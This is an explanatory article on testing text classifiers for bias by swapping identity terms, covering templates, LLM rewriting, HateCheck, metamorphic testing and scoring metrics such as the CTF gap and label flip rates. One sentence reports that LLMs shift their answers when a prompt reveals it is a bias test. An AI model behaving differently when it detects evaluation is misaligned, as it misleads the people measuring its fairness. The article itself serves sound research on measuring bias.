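# Fairness testing of text classifiers by swapping identity terms, and what robustness training does to group fairness

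## Text classifiers and the words that name groups of people

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into categories, such as spam or genuine mail, or toxic or harmless comments. Websites use classifiers to moderate discussions, and recruiters can use them to match people with jobs. Many classifiers react to identity terms, the words and phrases that name social groups ("gay", "Muslim", "woman"), even when those words don't affect the correct category. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) reported that their toxicity classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the sentences differ by one word and neither is insulting.

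An identity swap replaces one identity term in a text with another, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the classifier's output changes. Another way to look for unfairness is to gather many texts about each group and compare how often the classifier gets them wrong. The two tests can give conflicting results. Researchers have also tried to repair classifiers with robustness methods, which aim to keep a classifier reliable when its input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Whether those repairs make a classifier fairer to groups is a complicated question. Most of the founding experiments, from 2018 to 2022, also used models that are tiny by current standards, either small convolutional networks, which pick up short patterns of words, or relatives of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

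### Scores, thresholds and errors

A toxicity classifier outputs a score, and whoever runs it picks a threshold. Comments that score above it get the label "toxic", and the rest get "harmless". Garg and colleagues' classifier gave "Some people are Muslim" a score of 0.46 and "Some people are Christian" a score of 0.04. If the threshold is 0.5, both sentences count as harmless, and anyone who looks only at the labels will find nothing wrong. If it is 0.4, the classifier flags the sentence about Muslims but not the one about Christians.

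Once the threshold is fixed, every comment falls into one of four categories. Here are invented counts for 1,000 comments, 100 of them toxic.

| | Flagged as toxic | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic (100) | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Harmless (900) | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so a site that lowers it to catch more abuse usually flags more harmless comments too. The overall FPR can also be much lower than the FPR for comments that mention a particular group. Suppose 50 of the 900 harmless comments mention gay people and the classifier flags 20 of them. The FPR for those comments is 40%, against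 about 3% for the other 850.

How such a gap affects people depends on how a site uses the scores. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) distinguish "unintended bias", which is a property of the model, from unfairness, which is a harm that its use may cause. If a model scores every comment containing "gay" above the threshold and a site deletes high-scoring comments, it becomes hard to discuss anything for which one would naturally use the word. If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and then publish them, comments containing "gay" appear sooner, which disadvantages people who wrote about something else. Perhaps nobody is disadvantaged if the site publishes comments in batches.

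### How a harmless word comes to signal toxicity

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools for online discussion, traced the fault to the training data. Their classifier learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as overall, "homosexual" four times, and "Muslim" twice. "Heterosexual" was slightly rarer in toxic comments than overall.

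In the test set that Dixon and colleagues held back, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had about the same share, then 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 58%, of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic. A program trained only to reduce its errors on those comments is likely to do so by raising the score whenever the word appears. The network could in principle have used the context to tell an insult from a self-description, but the training data held too few harmless uses of the word for this shortcut to cause many errors.

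The data look like this partly because people do use these words as insults. The way researchers collect comments makes the problem worse, as Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) explain in their survey, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*. Harmful posts make up at most about 3% of tweets, so a random sample yields very few. Dataset builders instead search for keywords and topics known to attract abuse, which ties the searched-for words even more closely to the toxic label. Annotators then add their own prejudices when they label the posts.

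Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, describe the result as selection bias. They treat the training set as a skewed sample from a distribution without discrimination, and the skew can be undone by weighting some examples more than others. This framing is convenient, but the distribution without discrimination is partly an ideal. On a forum where users attack gay people more than straight people, a representative sample would still link the word "gay" with toxicity.

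Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, enough that the balance of toxic and harmless examples for each of the worst-affected terms matched that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, since toxic comments tend to be short and their network was sensitive to length. Instead of labeling each new passage, they assumed that published encyclopedia text was harmless, then checked 1,000 samples and found that 99.5% were. They also trained a control model with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages to test whether any extra text would have the same effect.

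They measured the effect on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting identity terms into fixed templates. For each term they took the absolute difference between its FPR and the overall FPR, then added up the differences. The targeted passages cut this sum by 29%, which left most of the disparity in place, while the random passages raised it by 5%. The corresponding sum for missed toxic sentences also fell, by 16%, so reducing the disparity in one kind of error did not increase it in the other. On ordinary comments, the model's ability to rank toxic ones above harmless ones barely changed.

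The remedy looked less effective on real comments. Jigsaw used it in Perspective, its public service for scoring toxicity, and *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compares the first version of the service with the sixth. The sixth version did better for most groups on comments under 100 characters, but there was much less change across comments of all lengths. Most of the added passages were short, because the imbalance was worst among short comments. Scores did not improve for short comments about Black or Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no examples. The remedy seems to help mainly with the groups and comment lengths that the added examples cover. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day.

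### The two tasks

Most experiments on this subject use one of two tasks. One is toxicity detection, in which the classifier must pick out comments rude or unreasonable enough to drive people from a discussion. The older data for this task are comments from Wikipedia, and Garg and colleagues trained on a public set of 160,000 of them.

The larger collection is Civil Comments, which Borkan and colleagues released in 2019. It holds 1.8 million comments on online news articles, all with human toxicity labels. For 450,000 of them, raters also marked which genders, religions, ethnicities, sexual orientations and disabilities the comment refers to. Raters catch phrases that a word list would miss, such as "same-sex marriage". The name "Jigsaw Toxicity" often refers to this collection, because Jigsaw offered it in a competition.

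The imbalance also appears in news comments. Raters judged 8% of all the comments toxic, but 28% of those about homosexual people and 23% of those about heterosexual people. The pattern is less simple than in the Wikipedia data, because toxicity is more common in comments about either orientation. Comments about men (15%) and women (14%) were also judged toxic more often than average.

The other task is to predict a person's occupation from a short biography. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations that ranged in size from professor (118,400 people) to rapper (1,406). They removed the opening sentence, which states the occupation, and had classifiers predict it from the rest. For example, a biography might say that "she" graduated with honours and has experience in patient support and diabetes,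 and the correct answer is "nurse". They used the pronouns to label each person as male or female.

The TPR is the natural number to watch here because a recruiter's software that fails to recognise a surgeon as a surgeon may never show her the job, whereas a false positive in moderation silences a harmless comment. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their simplest classifier, which recorded only which words a biography contains, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier got right. Used for recruiting, it would have understated women's already small share of the profession.

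They also deleted first names from the test biographies and swapped "he" with "she", "his" with "her" and so on throughout. This changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of people with the simplest classifier, and for 12.2% and 4.6% with two others.

### The group in the text and the group behind it

De-Arteaga and colleagues note that those percentages describe what the classifier would predict if the same biography used the other gender's words, not what would happen if the person were of the other gender. A different person would probably have written a different biography. Men and women may describe themselves differently or specialise in different branches of the same occupation, and swapping the pronouns doesn't change that. Garg and colleagues make the same distinction for toxicity, noting that their swaps change the content of a text but not anyone's actual identity.

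The gap is wider for online comments, because the people a comment mentions may not include its author. In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) separate the gender of the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the person speaking, and argue that each affects language in its own way. Swapping identity terms can change what a text says about people, including what the author says about himself in a sentence like "I am a gay man", but it can't change how the author writes.

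Classifiers can also treat groups differently because of how their members write, even when the text names no group. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) compares classifiers' predictions for tweets in African American English with their predictions for tweets in the English that white Americans use. A tweet in African American English may contain no identity term to swap, so a classifier could pass every swap test and still flag Black users more often because of their dialect. Researchers have concentrated on mentions of groups largely because, as Dixon and colleagues acknowledge, sites seldom know their users' demographics, whereas anyone can count the identity terms in a text.

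### Three meanings of "robust"

A classifier is robust to word substitution if its prediction stays the same when someone replaces words with others from a fixed list, usually of synonyms. Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) explain in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* why this might improve fairness. "She is a good singer" and "He is a good singer" should get the same sentiment label, so a classifier that ignores irrelevant substitutions ought to ignore that one. However, in the standard list, the substitutes for "girl" include "girls" and "women" but not "boy". Unless researchers add the gender pairs by hand, any benefit would have to come indirectly, from training that makes the classifier rely less on individual words in general.

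The other two kinds concern whole collections of text. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for such changes, describes both with one formula. It treats the training data as a mixture of domains, P = Σ q(d)·P(d), where P(d) is the distribution of texts in domain d and the weight q(d) is that domain's share of the whole. A domain might be a website or a demographic group. Robustness to a new data source means doing well on domains that had zero weight in training, such as a forum that contributed no comments. Robustness to changed group proportions means doing well when every group appears in training but the weights shift, even if all the weight moves to the group the classifier handles worst.

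In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) give a reason to expect that a classifier robust to new sources will also be fairer. They point out that a mention of an ethnic minority may predict toxicity very well on a white supremacist forum but far less well on a forum that welcomes diversity. A classifier that has to work on both can't rely on the mention, and should fall back on signs of toxicity that hold everywhere. This argument requires training sources that differ in how well the mention predicts toxicity. If gay people draw abuse at the same rate on every site in the training data, the link between the word "gay" and the toxicity label looks as dependable as any other.

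Robustness to changed group proportions is the kind most closely connected to fairness, because its goal is nearly a fairness goal already. On Civil Comments, Koh and colleagues measure a classifier's accuracy separately on the toxic and the harmless comments that mention each of eight groups, and grade it by the lowest result. A classifier that wrongly flags most harmless comments about Muslims gets a bad grade however well it does on the rest. But raising the lowest accuracy doesn't make the groups equal, and a method could widen the gap by improving the best group more than the worst. Koh and colleagues also caution that robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another.

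## How test sentences with swapped identity terms are made

A swap test needs pairs of texts that mention different groups but should receive the same label. Writing one pair is easy, but producing thousands that meet this condition and read naturally is hard. Researchers have tried methods ranging from fill-in-the-blank sentences to rewriting by large language models (LLMs), but none so far reliably meets both requirements.

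### Templates

A template is a sentence with blanks, such as "[NAME] is a/an [ADJ] [IDENTITY]" from the set that Dixon and colleagues built. A program fills the blanks from lists of names, adjectives and identity terms and outputs every combination, so ten names, twenty adjectives and fifty identity terms give 10,000 sentences. The adjective decides the label. For example, "Alex is a kind Muslim" is harmless and "Alex is a disgusting Muslim" is toxic. Swapping the identity term doesn't change the correct label, and nobody has to label the sentences one by one.

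Kiritchenko and Mohammad built the Equity Evaluation Corpus to check entries in a 2018 competition on emotion in text. It tests for bias in sentiment scores by swapping the person named in a sentence. One template is "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]", where the person can be "him" or "her", "my son" or "my daughter", or a name. They compared the scores of the male and female versions with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce.

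Template sentences are short and express a single idea, so they don't look much like real comments. They can also be less varied than their number suggests. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) used about 75,700 sentences from a later version of the Dixon set. Five templates produced all of them, and one template produced 72,000 (95%), so an average over the whole set mostly describes how a classifier handles that one template.

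### Swaps in real comments

Garg and colleagues also started from real comments. For a comment x and two identity terms a and a′, their function Φ(a,a′) replaces every a in x with a′ and every a′ with a. If x contains neither term, it produces nothing. The full set of test comments for x is the union of these results over all pairs of terms in a list A:

Φ_A(x) = ⋃ Φ(a,a′)(x), for all a ≠ a′ in A

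Each new text is a "counterfactual", the comment as it would read if it mentioned another group. The list has 50 terms, of which 47 are single words and three are two-word phrases. A comment with one of the single words therefore yields 49 counterfactuals, and a comment with two different ones yields 97.

Many of the swapped sentences are nonsense. The list of identity terms mixes nationalities, religions and sexual orientations, so "the American economy" becomes "the gay economy". Some terms also have other meanings, so "go straight home" becomes "go gay home". Garg and colleagues tested only comments of at most ten tokens (roughly, words), because a short sentence is more likely to still make sense after a swap.

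Replacing one word is often not enough. In "The statue of Christ is magnificent in the church", an example from Lohia's *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022), changing only "Christ" to "Vishnu" places a statue of a Hindu god in a church. Changing only the first word of "He and his friends" makes "his" refer to somebody else. Lohia's method swaps such words in every combination, then uses a grammar checker and language models to discard unrealistic results. "She is going to church" yields three variants: "He is going to church", "She is going to temple" and "He is going to temple".

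A sentence with four replaceable words has 2⁴ − 1 = 15 variants, even if each word has only one replacement. Lohia therefore uses a parser to separate independent clauses and changes only one clause at a time, which cuts "She is going to church, a white guy will be there too" from 15 variants to six. Lohia also replaces other words that influenced the prediction with their opposites, so "He is a polite white man" can become "She is a rude black woman" and keep its original label. This step is harder to defend, because a change in score may be due to the switch from "polite" to "rude" rather than to the identity terms.

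### When a swap changes the right answer

"That's so gay" uses "gay" as an insult, but people rarely use "straight" that way. A classifier can therefore correctly give "That's so gay" a higher toxicity score than "That's so straight", but a swap test would count the difference as a fault. Garg and colleagues call such a pair an asymmetric counterfactual because its two texts should have different labels. Stereotypes create the same problem, since a slander about one group may just seem strange when written about another. A classifier that must score both versions equally will either miss the abuse, which hurts the group it targets, or flag the harmless sentence.

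People disagree about which pairs are asymmetric. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, write that a fair model should score "All Moroccans are troublemakers" and "All Dutch are troublemakers" as equally hateful, because the sentences have the same structure and are equally negative. Someone who thinks the first does more harm in the Netherlands, where Moroccans are a minority, would want different scores. Garg and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the task and on the culture of the people who use the classifier, which makes a perfect generation function hard to define.

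Garg and colleagues instead use a rule of thumb, which is to test mainly comments that human raters labelled non-toxic. To see why this helps, suppose a sentence is toxic about one of the 50 listed groups and harmless about the other 49. If the original comment is the toxic one, all 49 swaps make it harmless, so requiring equal scores is wrong for every swap. If the original is harmless, only one of its 49 swaps is toxic, so the requirement is wrong only for that swap. They add that people are more likely to use a stereotype when attacking the stereotyped group than in a harmless comment about some other group. They therefore report results for toxic comments separately.

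The rule doesn't exclude every asymmetric pair. For example, a harmless comment about "black power" is likely to become toxic when the phrase is changed to "white power". In sentiment analysis, the asymmetric pairs may not mostly have one label. The rule also narrows what the test can find, because harmless comments can reveal excessive flagging but not whether a classifier overlooks abuse of one group more than another.

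Asymmetric pairs are common enough to matter. Garg and colleagues trained one classifier to ignore identity terms almost completely. Among the toxic comments that mention a group, it missed 83 that their ordinary classifier had caught. One author judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual.

### More plausible replacements

Choosing more carefully which identity terms replace which can partly remedy both nonsensical and asymmetric swaps. Bauer and colleagues compared four ways of doing this on Dutch social media posts. They drew up a list of 85 identity terms for the Netherlands instead of translating an English one, so it includes "Moroccan" but not "Sikh". They found 2,649 posts that contained at least one of the terms and generated new posts from them.

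| Method | How it picks the replacement | New posts |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Terms for the same kind of group and the same part of speech | 20,393 |
| Likelihood filter | Any other term on the list, if the new post is at least as probable under a language model | 49,104 |
| LLM with list | An LLM rewrites the post, with the 85 terms in its prompt | 21,562 |
| LLM without list | An LLM rewrites the post and chooses terms freely | 15,175 |

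The dictionary separates nouns from adjectives and also separates categories such as gender and religion, so the noun "woman" can become "man" or "transgender" but never "Muslim". This prevents errors such as "gay economy", but it fails when a word belongs in two entries. "Chinees" can be a noun for a Chinese person or an adjective, so the method changed "Chinees gehaald" (got Chinese takeaway) to "Turk gehaald" (fetched a Turk). It also changed "speak Dutch" to "speak Latina". Bauer and colleagues suggest "speak Belgian" as the correction, but Belgian isn't a language either.

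The likelihood filter comes from Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*. They used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to calculate how probable a sentence is. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the logarithms add up:

log P(x) = Σ log P(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

With a list of 77 terms, they made every possible swap and kept a new sentence x′ only if GPT-2 assigned it at least as high a probability as the original, P(x′) ≥ P(x). One of their examples is a post that tells Mexicans to go back to their countries. Replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" produces hate speech that someone might plausibly write, but replacing it with "women" produces an implausible post. The filter deliberately uses the stereotypes that GPT-2 learned from its training text. A sentence about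 terrorism should become less probable when "Muslim" is replaced with most other groups, so the filter drops those swaps, and the classifier can still treat the original as an attack on Muslims in particular.

To test the filter, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues took 500 posts from the social network Gab in which GPT-2 gave the original term a higher probability than any replacement, hid the term, and tried to guess it themselves from four options. They were right 74.88% of the time, against 25% for random guessing, so GPT-2 seems to identify posts that fit one group in particular. In another test, which is closer to what the filter does, they chose which of two swaps better preserved a post. They agreed with the model 63.07% of the time, a modest result against 50% for chance.

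Whether the filter keeps a pair also depends on which version of the sentence someone posted. If changing "Turks" to "Germans" makes the sentence less probable, the filter drops the pair, but it would keep the same pair if the posted sentence had said "Germans".

In Dutch, the filter accepted about 22% of the possible swaps, and many were bad. Dutch adjectives often take an ending that depends on the noun, but the filter accepted "jong mensen" for "young people", where grammar requires "jonge". It accepted "zielige Turks" ("pitiful Turkish"), where "zielige" needed a noun after it. It also accepted a swap that changed "coming out as a woman" to "coming out as young". Bauer and colleagues expected such sentences to have a low probability. If they used the original GPT-2, which OpenAI trained almost entirely on English, the failures are less surprising. Their word list added to the grammatical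 errors, because they included only one form of each adjective to keep the list simple.

### Rewriting by a language model

All of these methods depend on a list, so they can only test what is on it. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) argue in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* that word lists and templates ignore grammar, context and indirect references to a group, and miss any problem their makers didn't think of. They used LLMs to rewrite texts from Civil Comments, producing complex counterfactuals that the older methods couldn't.

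A model trained on human rewrites can also swap identity terms. For *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022), crowdworkers changed the gender, ethnicity or age of people in existing texts, producing 98,583 pairs to train such a model. Gender accounts for 70% of the rewrites and race or ethnicity for about 15%, so the model had far more training data for gender.

In the Dutch comparison, the LLMs repaired some of the grammar. Where a simple swap gave "een zwart" ("a black"), an LLM could write "a black person". But the version with the list in its prompt followed it too rigidly. The Dutch idiom "iemand zwart maken", literally "to make someone black", means to discredit someone. The LLM treated "zwart" as a skin colour and wrote "iemand wit maken" ("to make someone white"), which means nothing. It also changed "coming out as a woman" to a phrase that Bauer and colleagues translate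 as "coming out as old", although the Dutch word they print is "jong" ("young").

Without the list, the LLM usually stayed within the right category and changed "woman" in that sentence only to other genders. It also changed typically Dutch names to Arabic-sounding or English ones, which is useful because names can signal a group without mentioning it. However, it turned a Dutch football club's colours, "red, black and green", into "student, teacher and principal". An error like this is harder to catch automatically than a wrong adjective ending, because the new text is grammatical. Although the LLMs' rewrites were more natural, training on the likelihood filter's clumsy swaps gave fairer results.

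### HateCheck, a fixed set of test cases

Researchers can write one collection of test sentences, check it thoroughly and use it on every classifier, instead of generating new pairs for each one. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) did this for English hate speech in *HateCheck*. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, and listed 59 abilities that a detector might need. They kept 29 for which they could write cases with an undisputed answer, which ruled out humour, for instance.

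Eighteen of the 29 tests cover kinds of hate, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants", and other harmless cases deny a hateful claim ("No [IDENTITY] deserves to die") or object to one ("You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting"). Röttger and colleagues wrote 3,901 cases, most of them by filling 460 templates with terms for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators labelled each case. For 22 cases, fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. Röttger and colleagues removed these and all other cases made from the same templates, leaving 3,728.

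Every HateCheck case has a correct label, so the test can reveal errors that a pure swap test misses. A classifier that calls every sentence hateful passes any swap test because it treats all groups identically, but it fails all eleven of HateCheck's harmless categories. The templates also produce the same 421 sentences for each group, so results can be compared directly across groups. One BERT model that Röttger and colleagues trained on tweets correctly classified 34.9% of the sentences about women, compared with 69% to 74% for every other group.

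A good score on HateCheck tells us less than a bad one because it shows only that the classifier lacks the particular weaknesses in the suite. Each case is a separate short text, so HateCheck can't test whether a classifier understands a conversation, and a fixed suite becomes outdated as slurs and slang change. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) adds variety by having GPT-3.5 write new cases, which a second model checks. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but drops the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

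### Metamorphic testing

The swap test is a special case of what software engineers call metamorphic testing, which they use for programs whose correct output is unknown or impractical to determine. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, review 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with LLMs and describe the procedure in four steps. The tester picks a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input, runs the program on both, and checks whether the two outputs are related as they would be in a correct program. For example, a sentiment classifier should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label. Different labels reveal an error even if nobody has decided what the correct label is.

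In metamorphic testing, an identity swap is a transformation of the input, and the expected relation is that the classifier's output stays the same. This relation is false for asymmetric counterfactuals, where the swap should change the output. Metamorphic testing counts every violation as a fault, so a false relation produces false alarms that look exactly like real faults in the results.

Srinivasan and Abdel (2025), in *GenFair*, fill 15 templates with attributes such as religion, occupation and income, then vary the results using three software testing techniques. They take a representative value from each class of an attribute (equivalence partitioning), strengthen, weaken or negate an attribute (mutation), and push attributes such as age and experience to their extremes (boundary value analysis). They then apply eight relations to produce follow-up prompts, for example by removing one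 attribute or replacing all of them. They send each original prompt and its follow-up to an LLM, label the tone of each reply (happy, sad or angry, for example), and count a fault when the tones violate the relation.

GPT-4.0 failed 73% of GenFair's sentence pairs, and LLaMA-3.0 failed 69%. The same models failed 54% and 51% of pairs made from plain templates, and 39% and 36% of pairs made by ASTRAEA, an earlier tool that builds sentences from grammar rules. Srinivasan and Abdel take the higher rates to mean that GenFair finds more unfairness.

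Srinivasan and Abdel's fault rate of 73% may include many differences that have nothing to do with unfairness. Some of their test pairs change more than identity. One changes a male nurse who "is recognized" for his patient care into a female nurse who "is not recognized", and a reply to the second prompt should sound different. Another changes a female beginner engineer into a male senior one, who needs different career advice. They also report two different settings for the randomness of the models' word choice, and under the more random one the tone could change between two replies to the same prompt.

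### How much the wording matters

A template's writer has to choose one phrasing among many. To see how much the choice matters, Seshadri and colleagues reworded published templates by changing the tense, switching between active and passive voice, using synonyms or adding a few words. For example, "[NAME] is a/an [ADJ] [IDENTITY]" became "[NAME] can be described as a/an [ADJ] [IDENTITY]". A small group of experts voted on which versions to keep. The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, separately for each task and tested it.

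For toxicity, a comparison of five original templates with 43 rewordings used the same sums of disparities between identity terms as Dixon and colleagues. With the rewordings, the sum for false positives fell from 7.69 to 5.78 (25%), while the sum for missed toxic sentences rose from 1.22 to 2.77 (127%). In sentiment analysis, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the conclusion about gender bias. Nine removed a significant difference in favour of men, three introduced one, and one reversed it. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, switching from active to passive voice alone reversed the gender gap.

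Some of this variation may be legitimate, since "can be described as" is more guarded than "is", and Seshadri and colleagues didn't require exact paraphrases. But a bias score from a handful of templates clearly depends on which templates are used. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) found the same with two other bias benchmarks, where small changes such as paraphrasing altered both the measured amount of bias and the ranking of models.

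Recent work on LLMs finds smaller but still noticeable effects, and helps separate the effect of wording from chance. *BiAxisBias* (2026) put five equivalent questions about each statement to eight models, and the answer changed at least once in 17.1% of 1,600 combinations of model and statement. In a matched comparison, using three different wordings changed 10.5% of answers on average, while repeating one wording three times changed 6.3%, so more than half of the apparent effect of wording in that comparison could be random variation. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable, with most of the changes among the middle-ranked models.

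*BanglaBBQ* (2026), a question-answering test about stereotypes in Bangladesh, shows a larger effect of prompt wording on scores. GPT-4.1-mini's bias score in English ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 across three wordings. The direction of the bias never changed, but in Bangla, Qwen3-8B was the least biased of three models under one wording and the most biased under another. Part of that reversal may come from a change in the software that ran the model. The direction of a model's bias thus seems more reliable than its measured size, and comparisons between models need the same wording.

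LLMs may also detect a bias test and respond differently. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reports that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention to gender or showed that it was a test. Published templates may also have been in the models' training data. Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues checked for this in *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic bias in six models that choose among labels instead of writing text. They found little sign that the models had memorised the test or adapted to its original wording.

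## Scoring how much the predictions change

Once testers have pairs of texts, they need a number for how differently the classifier treats them. Garg and colleagues give both a strict criterion and an average. By the criterion, a classifier f is counterfactually fair with tolerance ε if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every swapped version x′ in Φ(x)

A single swap that moves the score by more than ε is enough to fail. With 50 identity terms and many nonsensical swaps, almost any classifier would fail at a small ε, so researchers usually report the average instead. This is the counterfactual token fairness (CTF) gap:

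CTF gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ in Φ(x)

The gap for a dataset is the average gap over all texts that have at least one swap. Suppose a comment scores 0.9 and its two swapped versions score 0.2 and 0.3. The differences are 0.7 and 0.6, so the comment's gap is their average, 0.65. The classifier meets the strict criterion on this comment only if ε is at least 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, the site would flag the original but neither swapped version.

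Garg and colleagues' ordinary classifier had a gap of 0.140 on short harmless comments. Because this is an average, it could come from moderate changes everywhere or from very large changes for a few terms.

### Changed scores and changed labels

The CTF gap does not depend on the threshold. If two versions of a comment score 0.51 and 0.49, the gap is only 0.02, but at a threshold of 0.5 the site flags one and publishes the other. If they score 0.95 and 0.55, the gap is 0.40, but the site flags both.

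The label flip rate is the share of pairs whose two texts get different labels. It is closer to what users experience, and it works for classifiers that output only a label, as many LLMs do. If "toxic" counts as 1 and "harmless" as 0, the CTF gap and the flip rate are the same number. But the flip rate depends on the threshold and on what counts as a pair. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave four current LLMs the 421 HateCheck sentences that exist for all seven groups. They counted a sentence as changed if the verdict differed for any group. Depending on the model, 0.9% to 10.5% of the hateful sentences changed. Seven groups make 21 pairs per sentence, and if only one group's verdict differs, only six of those pairs get different labels. The 10.5% of sentences could therefore be as little as 3% of pairs.

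A flip rate also leaves out every change that stays on one side of the threshold. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-32B whether biographies from the *Bias in Bios* collection described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than an ordinary rewording did. But changing a biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, which cuts the odds by roughly 40%. The log-odds were usually so far from the threshold that a shift of this size didn't change the answer. Someone could reasonably call this bias negligible if they use only the answers, but not if they rank candidates by score.

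### Many names in the same sentence

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, tested names instead of identity terms. They took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, replaced a pronoun such as "he" or "she" with the names of many controversial public figures, one at a time, and scored every version. Below, x is the original comment and xₙ is the version with name n.

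| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| ScoreSens, for one name | Average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all comments |
| ScoreDev | Standard deviation of f(xₙ) across names, averaged over comments |
| ScoreRange | Highest f(xₙ) minus lowest, averaged over comments |
| LabelDist | 1 − (comments flagged in both versions ÷ comments flagged in at least one), averaged over names |

ScoreSens is signed, so it shows whether a name raises or lowers the score. In comments from Reddit, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average and others lowered it by almost 0.02. These average shifts are small, but the ScoreRange was over 0.10 in all four sources, so the choice of name could change a single comment's score considerably.

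LabelDist ranged from 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this to mean that roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic could change label. LabelDist is this high partly because it leaves out comments labelled non-toxic in both versions. If a classifier flags 10 of 1,000 comments with the pronoun and 9 with a name, and 8 comments are flagged both times, then 11 are flagged at least once and LabelDist is 1 − 8/11, or 0.27. The flip rate is only 3 in 1,000 because it includes all the comments.

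The scores also changed more for comments that started with a low score (correlation −0.48). The same classifier would therefore look more stable on a test set full of blatant abuse than on a set of mild comments.

Some of these changes are justified because names carry meaning. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should not get the same sentiment score. *Automated Ableism* (2023) applies the same measures to terms for social groups, where this justification is weaker. Adding certain disability terms lowered the sentiment score by 0.25 in the program VADER and by 0.21 in TextBlob.

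### Compared with whom?

Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers and found 26 metrics that compare a model's performance across groups. They showed that 22 of them are versions of three basic comparisons. For swap tests, let s₁, s₂ and so on be the scores of one sentence when it mentions each group in turn:

- A pairwise comparison averages |sᵢ − sⱼ| over all pairs of groups.
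- A background comparison averages |sᵢ − b|, where b is the score of some reference, such as the original sentence, a privileged group or all groups together.
- A multi-group comparison puts all the scores into one function, such as the highest minus the lowest.

The CTF gap is a background comparison that uses the original sentence as its reference. ScoreSens is also a background comparison and is reported separately for each name. ScoreDev and ScoreRange are multi-group comparisons.

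The choice can change which group seems to have the problem. Here are invented toxicity scores for two harmless sentences that originally mentioned Christians, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Group | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Average distance from original | Average distance from other groups | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian (original) | 0.10 | 0.44 | – | 0.18 | – |
| Muslim | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0 of 2 |
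| Jewish | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 1 of 2 |

Muslims look worst off when scores are compared with the original. Counting flipped labels points to Jews instead, because the only sentence the site would remove is the one that mentions them. The pairwise comparison singles out Christians, which a comparison with the original can never do because they are the reference. The same six scores also give different overall numbers, with a CTF gap of 0.18, an average pairwise distance of about 0.16 and an average range of about 0.24. Comparing the gap from one paper with the range from another therefore tells a reader very little.

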